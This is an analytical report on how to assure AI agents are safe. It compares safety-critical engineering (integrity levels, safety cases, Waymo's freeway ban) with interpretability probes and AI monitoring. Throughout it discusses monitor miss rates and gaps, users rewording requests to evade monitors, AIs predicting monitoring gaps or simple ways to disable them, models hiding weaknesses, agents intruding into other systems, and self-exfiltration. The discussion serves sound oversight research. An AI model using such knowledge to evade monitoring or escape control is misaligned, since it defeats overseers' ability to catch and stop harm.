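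The absence of an alarm would be much stronger evidence that a model is not deceptive if researchers understood every mechanism in the model and could check that none served deception. Such understanding was one aim of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes what it does. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team in this field, once hoped to achieve it, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he argued that it is not a realistic route to high reliability. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to compare their explanations with. They can find evidence of deception, but to rule it out they would need to know how much of the model they must understand, and even 99.99% might not be enough.

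Nanda still sees value in the work, and is equally doubtful that tests of behaviour alone could reliably control a superintelligent system. Internal monitors are worth adding because they use little computing power and may make different mistakes from other checks. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same cases. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help considerably if other methods filled the gaps.

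One commenter on Nanda's essay replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. They would then not need to prove that the rest was harmless. But the part they kept would still have to do useful work, and existing methods are nowhere near achieving this. Nanda's argument is also weakened because in 2025 Nanda counted reading the chain of thought among the promising alternatives, and it has since become less dependable. Internal tools may therefore matter more now, even if they have not become more reliable.

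*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Nanda's team turned from full reverse-engineering to practical problems. The team now judges methods by their performance on a measurable task and tries the simplest method first. An important reason for the change was its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reduce the error with which they reconstruct activations, but found it hard to say what a smaller error was good for. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had predicted that probes built on sparse-autoencoder features would carry over better to new data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget information. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best direction came from a single pair of prompts,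 not from a sparse autoencoder. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

Critics object that this way of judging research favours the wrong work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with methods that never look inside the model. Researchers then keep whichever methods do well on the task, whether or not those methods explain anything. The team's best answer is that the task can itself require understanding. For example, one group of researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and challenge another group to find it.

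In the discussion below the *Pragmatic Vision* post, one commenter defends fundamental research more broadly, arguing that curiosity drives the most important discoveries and that their uses are almost impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin, on this view, could not have justified their work by its expected benefits within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, so anyone who thinks such steps can reduce the risk should generally prefer them. DeepMind's team regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not ask for ambitious work to stop. It also allows curiosity-driven projects, as long as they have a time limit and end with a test on a real task.

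The practical side has the better case when a monitor raises an alarm. The alarm only has to start an investigation, and a partly understood signal can do that. For example, descriptions of Claude's activations led Anthropic to faulty training examples. The ambitious side has a stronger case when no alarm sounds, because a company would need a nearly complete account of a model's mechanisms to conclude that the model has no harmful goal, and nobody has one for any leading model.

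## How do safety-critical industries decide that a system may enter service?

Aviation, rail, nuclear and chemical engineers rarely have a complete account of how their machines work either, at least where complex software is involved. They start with the harm they want to prevent and list the ways the system could cause it. They then decide how often each is acceptable, derive requirements for the parts, and gather evidence that the parts meet them. People outside the design team check the reasoning. An authority then gives permission for the system to enter service, which it can later withdraw.

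### From a hazard to a number

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as excess pressure in a chemical reactor. To find hazards, a team at a process plant typically goes through the design pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with more flow than intended, less flow, no flow, or reverse flow. Engineers also start with a possible accident and work backward to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

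Safety-critical industries then have to decide how much risk to accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers in all but exceptional cases. It sets the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000 and treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means taking each further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that companies should therefore measure their software's reliability where they can, because a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

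In an invented example, the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once every five years, and a relief valve fails to open one time in 100. With the valve alone, the reactor would burst 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year. If the company accepts only one burst in 100,000 years, it needs an automatic shutdown system that fails in at most 0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.005 of emergencies, or one in 200.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protective functions that have to act at most once a year, the level depends on the average chance of failing when needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, it depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table also shows how long a failure-free test must be to give 95% confidence that a system meets the weaker limit of each range.

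| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Failure-free trials required | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

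At one failure in 200 emergencies, the reactor's shutdown system has to meet SIL 2.

A monitor on an AI agent is also a protective function, and its miss rate is its chance of failing when needed. Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse missed 6.9% of harmful chunks, which is within the range for SIL 1. The probe that Google DeepMind selected missed 42% of rewritten attacks, which is outside all four SIL ranges. Even the first comparison is too generous, because these ranges assume that the function is needed at most once a year, and a large operator's agents will do something harmful far more often. If they commit ten harmful acts a month, a monitor with a 6.9% miss rate misses one about every six weeks. That is roughly 0.001 misses an hour, nearly 100 times the hourly limit for SIL 1.

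IEC 61508 also has requirements that aren't numerical. Engineers can calculate how often hardware will wear out, but software fails because of mistakes in its design, so the standard prescribes software development methods that become stricter at each higher level. The calculation also assumes that emergencies occur independently of the safeguard's weaknesses. That is true of excess pressure, but a user who wants to misuse an agent will keep rewording a request until the monitor misses it.

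### The safety case

In many industries, a system may enter service if the company can show that it has followed a detailed standard. For new technology, regulators increasingly set an objective and leave the developer to argue that the system meets it, according to Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021). This argument is called a safety case. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

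A common format combines a claim about the system, the facts that support it as evidence, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. "The reactor is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until they reach ones they can settle with evidence, such as "the shutdown valve closes within ten seconds". They must also justify the division, because the smaller claims could all be true and still leave out a hazard. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) adds that a useful claim must state its conditions explicitly, because no system is dependable in all respects and all circumstances.

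Bloomfield and colleagues ask engineers to look actively for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test in which the valve stuck. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. For instance, the valve may have passed every test, but the tests used clean water and the valve carries a sticky liquid in use. Much of the earlier criticism of deception probes was undercutting, because it showed that the prompt could have revealed the answer.

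A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. The official review found that those responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. It also criticised the company that was meant to check their work independently. IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent as the potential consequences become more serious, from at least a separate person at the lowest level to a separate organisation at the highest.

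### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Testing can support the less demanding claims in the table. Running a shutdown system 299 times is feasible. Protective systems are often easier to test than systems that run continuously, because each trial counts as one complete emergency.

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). By the same reasoning as for a monitor's false-alarm limit, 95% confidence requires this chance to be no more than 5%:

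e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, t is about 3 billion hours, which would take one machine 342,000 years and a thousand machines 342 years.

Civil aviation limits catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement is not unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in that time, and an aircraft has many such systems. The paper also notes that the limit excludes software faults. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4 but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

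In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used published data on six programs to examine whether engineers could fix each fault as it appears and predict how reliable the program will become. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met an aviation-style target, and the last fault alone would take 340,000 years of running to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults appear first, which leaves the rare ones. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

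Engineers also have other evidence, such as a good record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if somebody starts with no opinion and a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. A mathematical proof can add more, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate. Combining such evidence with failure-free testing helps, but not enough to reach 10⁻⁹.

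AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of an agent at once. Running 100,000 copies would accumulate 3 billion hours in less than three and a half years. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure from testing applies only if the test cases are representative of real use, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Agents that recognise tests make this problem worse because they may behave differently in real use. A new version of the model would also restart the count of hours unless the developer could show that nothing relevant had changed.

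### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of a learned system that entered service before anyone could measure its fatal accident rate. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. The same test for injuries could take only a few million miles. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

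The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This 82% reduction is too large to be due to chance. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 such crashes, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The company did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, published the data, and followed methods from peer-reviewed papers.

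Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, although its 271 million is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo's miles also come from many versions of the software, so the total describes the service over the years rather than the version now on the road. In a discussion on a safety engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman, the main author of a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, called Kalra and Paddock's 2016 paper dated and said later work had found further limits to such calculations.

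Before a new version enters service, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough. The crash figures serve as a later check. California now requires this approach. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to offer a commercial service. Its cars must cover at least 50,000 miles in each phase. An average human driver would cause about 0.04 reported injuries over that distance, so even a phase with no injuries would be little evidence about the injury rate. The test miles can expose gross faults, but the rest of the evidence for safety has to come from the safety case and from reports once the cars are in service.

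It therefore matters a great deal how closely the regulator examines a safety case. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that companies submit a description of how their evidence supports the case, but not all of the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. The department expects companies to keep refining the case throughout the system's life.

The rules also let the department limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. On 11 November 2026, the department banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another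 car tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. The department said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Nobody was hurt in the construction closure, and Waymo said that there had been no collisions there. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that Waymo also paused freeway trips in its other markets, and that this was the second time in 2026 that it had halted them in California.

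The ban is consistent with the 82% reduction because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. The department acted on a repeated precursor of accidents without waiting for an accident, and restricted only the conditions in which the problem had appeared. The department can go further, as when another company, Cruise, lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits, according to a paper from the California State Assembly.

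### Run-time assurance and the time to react

If nobody can show that a complex component is reliable enough, engineers can try to make its failures harmless. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with one simple enough to verify. A decision module, which must also be simple, lets the complex controller run as long as the system stays in a state from which the simple one can recover it. Sha later gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller has a backup based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

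ASTM F3269, an aviation standard revised in 2021, applies the same principle under the name run-time assurance. A safety monitor checks the aircraft's condition and the complex function's commands. If either is close to crossing a safety limit, a switch transfers control to a recovery function, such as one that levels the wings and climbs. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the strongest evidence, because safety no longer depends on the complex function being right.

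The switch has to happen early enough. If t_d is the time needed to detect the problem, t_r the time needed to react and t_h the time before harm occurs, the design works only if

t_d + t_r < t_h

A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If detecting the danger and starting to brake takes half a second, it covers another 10 metres. The monitor therefore has to step in at least 50 metres before a fence, while the drone is still in no danger. Car makers call the time available to respond the fault-tolerant time interval, and process engineers call it the process safety time.

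For a software agent, the time available to a monitor depends on the harness as much as on the action, since even a slow monitor is fast enough if the harness waits for its result before running a command. The same is not true of harm that builds up over many steps. In the Hugging Face incident, detection came in time but the reaction came too late.

A design also needs a safe state to switch to. A train can usually stop on the track, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. The safeguard can itself cause harm. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that automatic emergency braking may cause a crash if the car brakes hard for no reason. Pausing an agent can also do harm if it leaves a database half converted. Engineers can sometimes create a safe state where none exists. For example, if the harness moves deleted folders to a holding area for 30 days, the customer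 data can still be recovered when an alarm comes an hour late.

An activation probe fits this design less well than it seems. The drone's monitor measures distance, and engineers can calculate which distances are safe. They have no such calculation for something like deception, which a probe estimates, and the probe is itself a learned component that may fail on unfamiliar data. A rule in the harness that prevents an agent from writing outside one folder is much closer to what Sha had in mind. The rule is crude and will not stop harm inside the folder, but engineers can check that it works as intended.

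### When safeguards fail together

The reactor calculation multiplied the valve's failure rate by that of the shutdown system, which is correct only if the two fail independently. On that assumption, both fail once in 20,000 emergencies. If residue blocks the pipe leading to both the valve and the pressure sensor once in 1,000 emergencies, that single cause is 20 times as likely as both safeguards failing separately. The reactor would then burst about once in 4,800 years instead of once in 100,000, and a better shutdown system would barely change this. When one cause disables several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They try to prevent such failures by giving safeguards separate pipes, power supplies and locations, and by using different kinds of device.

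Separation works less well against design faults. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The benefit of backup software depends on that independence. A system might run three versions once a second and decide by majority vote, with each version failing once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per hour. If they don't, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100.

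Testing can't show which of these is closer to the truth. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, they would probably run side by side for a century without a joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that their failures are independent.

One reason for joint failures, Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. The same applies to monitors. Imagine that a tenth of harmful acts are subtle, and that each of two monitors misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss

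0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8%

Multiplying the two monitors' overall miss rates would give a combined miss rate of 1%. In this example, the second monitor adds only about a third of the protection an operator would expect, even though the monitors are independent on any given act.

A probe and a monitor that reads text use different evidence, but they may still fail for the same reason. An agent that wrongly treats real people as simulated may go undetected by both, or the operator may have left both switched off in the same sandbox. A backup copy of the files would still work in either case if the agent cannot reach it.

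### Standards for learned components

Traditional safety engineering assumes that a responsible person can take over, that the system behaves the same way each time, and that engineers have completely described its task and surroundings before it starts work. Rueß and Burton explain that learned systems break these assumptions. For example, developers train a network on examples of pedestrians because nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely addresses the problem, though it advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

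UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that reached its third edition in 2023, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a technology or pass mark. It lists many hazards and mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment. After release, developers must keep checking the argument through safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to specific claims. For example, a developer might claim that its driverless cars enter closed construction zones less than once in ten million miles. If three cars entered one on the same day, that would be evidence against the claim even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to revise the case or the car.

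ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers derive requirements for the learned component from the vehicle's safety requirements. They also set requirements for the training data, check it and keep records of it, much as engineers do for a physical part. If a network has to detect pedestrians at night, developers have to show that the data contains enough pedestrians in the relevant night-time lighting conditions. The specification also covers monitoring in use and retraining, and it calls for an argument that the remaining errors are acceptable in that vehicle. For example, a higher camera error rate may be acceptable if radar backs up the camera.

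The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has given more detail on what people need to know about how a system works. Its March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Pilots and air traffic controllers need to understand how the system reached a result, in enough detail and early enough to act on it. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need information to analyse the system's behaviour during development or after an incident. How much explanation EASA expects depends on who needs it and what the system does, but it does not expect a full account of the network's mechanisms.

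Under the guidance, checks during operation should confirm that inputs are within the range where the developer has shown good performance, and that outputs and the system's confidence in them stay within set limits. The system should report deviations to its users and record them for investigators. EASA accepts that developers may not be able to open the "black box" as far as needed, in which case they have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as human supervision or a conventional backup. In November 2025, the agency published its first proposal to turn this approach into formal specifications, again for systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

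The check on inputs would be the hardest to apply to a language-model agent. The makers of a camera system that recognises runways can list the altitudes, approach angles and weather in which they tested it, and software can compare each flight with that list. A coding agent may receive any text from a user, file or website. Its developer could restrict the agent to certain tools, folders and kinds of task, and check those limits in ordinary software, but no one knows how to define a boundary for the text itself.

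## What would a safety case that relies on internal monitoring have to show?

Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent work on its code all day, editing files, running commands and merging changes into the product. The company wants to argue that this is acceptably safe while an activation probe monitors the agent. To be testable, its claim has to name a setting and a limit, such as "while working on this code with these tools, the agent causes an irreversible loss at most once in ten years". The company then has to support five smaller claims: it knows the hazards, it monitors all the activity in which they can arise, the monitor detects unsafe attempts, a person or an automated system stops them in time, and all of this remains true after updates.

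A company needs the full argument only if the agent would not be safe enough without the probe. If other safeguards make the agent safe enough, the company can still run the probe as an extra check.

### Knowing the hazards

The company can find the hazards by going through everything the agent can reach and asking what could go wrong. The agent might delete data that nobody can restore, send passwords or customer records outside the company, add a security flaw to the product, or weaken the monitoring. Each of these could result from misuse, misbehaviour or honest error, which makes twelve combinations.

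One probe will cover only some combinations of harm and cause. A deception probe might catch an agent that deliberately adds and hides a security flaw, but it won't catch one that adds the same flaw by mistake, because there is no deception to detect. The company therefore has to state which safeguard covers each combination. For mistakes, this will often be a code review or a backup.

### Monitoring all the relevant activity

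Even a good monitor can't detect anything in traffic it never receives. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the filters' accuracy would not have revealed it, because the filters weren't running on those chats. They were meant to catch misuse, but a monitor for misbehaviour could have the same gap.

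Evidence of coverage has to come from another source. For example, the company could compare every model call in its billing records with every call the monitor scored, and account for each difference. It would then know what share of its traffic it monitors, but not what share of unsafe attempts it monitors.

### Detecting unsafe attempts

To measure detection, the company needs unsafe cases. The calculation is the same as for false-alarm limits. A monitor that misses 10% of unsafe cases would catch all of 29 independent unsafe cases only 4.7% of the time, so 29 cases without a miss support a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. A single miss considerably increases the number of cases needed.

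| Detection rate to show (95% confidence) | Cases needed if the monitor misses none | Cases needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 9 | 14 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Real cases are scarce, so even 29 may be hard to find. When OpenAI tested its monitor for long tasks, it replayed only a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. Known incidents are also a biased sample. If a company knows of 29 incidents because a chain-of-thought monitor flagged them, and a probe catches all 29, the result is evidence only that the probe can detect misbehaviour that agents write about in their chain of thought.

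Researchers therefore create their own examples of misbehavior. Apollo Research wants a nearly unlimited supply of agent sessions with reliable labels, from sources it can refresh as agents change. One way to produce them is to give an agent both an ordinary task and a harmful side task, as FAR.AI did. But a monitor that catches such an agent might miss one that misbehaves without being told to. Thirty versions of one planted deletion should also be counted as closer to one example than to thirty.

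In July 2026, Apollo tested Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code partly by inserting failures of varying severity into real coding sessions (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). The setting is therefore realistic, although the failures are artificial. The reviewer reads text, but the method would also work for a probe if the testers ran the altered sessions through the model again.

### Using two monitors

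A company that can't show a low miss rate for one monitor may add another. If a probe and a text monitor each miss 10% of unsafe attempts, and their misses are independent, then only 1% of unsafe attempts get past both.

Engineers often allow for common-cause failures by assuming that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures also disables the other. If each monitor misses 10% of attempts and that share is 20%, both miss 2% of attempts for a common reason. Each also misses 8% for its own reasons, and these misses coincide in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of attempts. In total, both monitors miss about 2.6% of attempts, compared with 1% if they were independent.

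The 20% is an assumption, and testing each monitor separately cannot confirm it. The company has to run both on the same unsafe cases and count those that both miss. A second monitor may make the agent safer, but to support a joint miss rate of at most 1%, the company would still need 299 unsafe cases without a joint miss, as many as for a single monitor with 99% detection.

### Stopping the attempt in time

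How quickly the company has to respond depends on the hazard. A security flaw does no harm until the company releases the code, which may take days, but a deletion does harm as soon as the command runs. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. That is quick enough for the flaw but not for the deletion, unless the harness holds each command until the monitor has checked it. The 35 seconds start at the instruction, so they don't include the time needed to detect the problem.

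Apollo's test raised the related question of when a monitor should step in. It can block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Early blocking also stops a good deal of harmless work, but waiting leaves only a few steps at which the monitor can act. If the response is to ask the user for approval, the company also has to show that users understand what they are approving, which is hard when a task runs for days.

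The company should therefore measure a separate response rate for each hazard. A single average could hide that the company catches nearly every security flaw before release but almost no deletions.

### Staying valid after an update

Evidence about one version of the agent may not apply to the next. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that a company that buys access to a model may not learn that the provider has changed it. Unlike an aircraft maker, the company cannot simply certify one configuration and keep it.

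A safety case that relies on internal monitoring has little research to draw on. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems. It classed 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. These counts measure the amount of published research, not its quality, and one person did the screening, but the imbalance is large.

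Without published methods, the company would have to repeat its tests. If the model changes every month and each version needs 29 unsafe cases, the company would need 348 cases a year. Many would have to be new, because the company can't test the probe on cases it has already used to refit the probe. Refitting may not be enough, since UK AISI found that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The company should therefore decide in advance what it will do if a new version fails the test, such as keeping the old model or withdrawing the agent's permission to merge code.

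### How much the monitor reduces the risk

The monitor stops an unsafe attempt only if it covers the attempt, detects it and triggers a response in time. With 95% coverage, 70% detection and 90% timely response, the share of unsafe attempts stopped is

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 59.9%

The coverage figure is slightly above METR and Redwood Research's highest estimate for OpenAI in July. The detection figure is close to that of the better monitors in Gao's audit, with false alarms limited to 5%. The response figure is an assumption. Each rate applies to what remains after the previous step, so 70% is the detection rate for attempts in monitored traffic.

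About 40% of attempts succeed, so the monitor reduces the risk 2.5-fold. IEC 61508 requires more than a tenfold reduction even at its lowest level for a protective function used on demand.

| Coverage | Detection | Timely response | Attempts stopped | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 90% | 59.9% | 2.5-fold |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 77.0% | 4.3-fold |
| 95% | 100% | 90% | 85.5% | 6.9-fold |
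| 99% | 90% | 99% | 88.2% | 8.5-fold |
| 99% | 95% | 99% | 93.1% | 14.5-fold |

Even a perfect probe would give only a 6.9-fold reduction, because 14.5% of attempts happen outside its coverage or too fast for the response. Raising coverage and timely response to 99% would give a larger reduction, even with a probe that misses one attempt in ten. If the rates of coverage, detection and timely response were equal, each would have to exceed 96.5% for a tenfold reduction. Adding a second monitor doesn't raise the 6.9-fold limit if coverage and response stay the same. The reduction is 6.0-fold if the two monitors together miss 2.6% of attempts, and 6.5-fold if they miss 1%.

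The company's limit was one irreversible loss in ten years. If its agents attempt ten irreversible deletions a year, the monitor's 2.5-fold reduction leaves four. Suppose the harness also moves deleted files to a holding area that the agent can't reach, and that recovery fails once in 100 times. This further 100-fold reduction lowers the expected number of losses to 0.04 a year, or one in 25 years, which is within the limit. But the holding area does nothing about stolen passwords, so the company would need other safeguards, such as not giving the agent any passwords. The result also depends on the assumed ten attempts a year, and nobody knows the true number for any real agent.

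The company could test the whole chain at once instead of measuring three rates and multiplying them. It would plant harmless imitations of unsafe attempts at random points in all its agents' work, including unmonitored work, and count how many the system stopped in time. Stopping 29 out of 29 would support a tenfold reduction for attempts of that kind. A system with a true stopping rate of 59.9% would pass this test about once in three million tries.

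### The 2024 framework for scheming

Published safety arguments for AI agents have mostly avoided such numbers. An early attempt was *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), in which Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered an AI system that pursues unintended goals covertly and strategically. They split the probability of an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

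The 40% of unsafe attempts that get past the company's monitor belongs in the last factor. The researchers used the formula to organise the argument and warned that any probabilities put into it would very likely be miscalibrated. The same caution applies to the coding-agent example. It is more reliable for identifying which part of the system limits the risk reduction than for estimating how often files will disappear.

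Balesni and colleagues proposed that a developer could argue that its model is unable to scheme, that it could not cause serious harm even if it schemed, or that control measures would prevent the harm. In 2024, they thought leading models were close to being capable of the reasoning that scheming requires, but only in ways that were easy to oversee. Since then, agents have broken into another company's systems and become better at solving problems without writing out the steps. It is therefore harder to argue that a model is unable to scheme or cause serious harm, so safety cases must rely more on control measures, including monitoring. The framework requires developers to test these measures extensively, assuming that the model is trying to defeat them. The researchers acknowledged that many of the assumptions behind their arguments had not been confidently met.

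### What safety engineers criticise

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. The paper comes from the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases. Its main criticism is that most AI safety cases start when the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds nothing bad enough to stop the release, and concludes that it is safe. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and testing whether it can survive hitting birds is one check on those decisions.

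For an agent, these decisions would include how much of its reasoning the developer leaves in readable text and whether training rewards the agent for evading monitors. A company that adds a probe to a finished model cannot change either decision. It could ask the developer for evidence about them, but a safety case based only on the probe would not cover these decisions.

Feakins and colleagues also found mistakes in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. A company would make the same mistake if it cited a probe's AUROC as proof that its agent is safe to deploy.

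OpenAI has partly accepted the point about starting early. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

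### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has gone further than most AI developers by publishing an argument about the risk from its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, concluded that the risk of a model's own actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The 186-page August 2026 report rates the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, examines that report claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

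Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning harm without writing about it. It then argues that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been discovered, that misalignment limited to certain situations is unlikely to cause much harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophes. It acknowledges that many of these claims fail if the models do have strong covert capabilities. This is a common-cause failure in the argument, because a model that can plan without writing would also be harder for Anthropic's monitors to catch.

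Those monitors are language models that read text, so the case relies mainly on external monitoring for misbehaviour by live agents. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reads every output that includes extended reasoning from the most common agent set-ups, for most internal users. Another, built on Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts, but only for a 25% sample of potentially high-impact tool calls from common coding set-ups. The extra sample is 0.2% for other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If Anthropic chooses each call independently and an agent makes 100 such calls, there is an 18% chance that a monitor reads at least one of them through this sample.

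A second stage filters the alerts before Anthropic's researchers review about 50 sessions a week by hand. According to Mowshowitz, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. A detection rate for the first stage alone would therefore have been far too high. Anthropic also admits that an AI with enough knowledge of its situation could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It reports that when its models were asked to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, they did not mention these. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that intended to use a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

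Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for disclosing so much but finds the argument weaker than expected. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself out of the company, and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic chose the list and designed its defences with it in mind, so success against those eight is little evidence about any others. The list also covers only intentional harm, but much of the damage in the Hugging Face incident was a side effect of agents pursuing something else.

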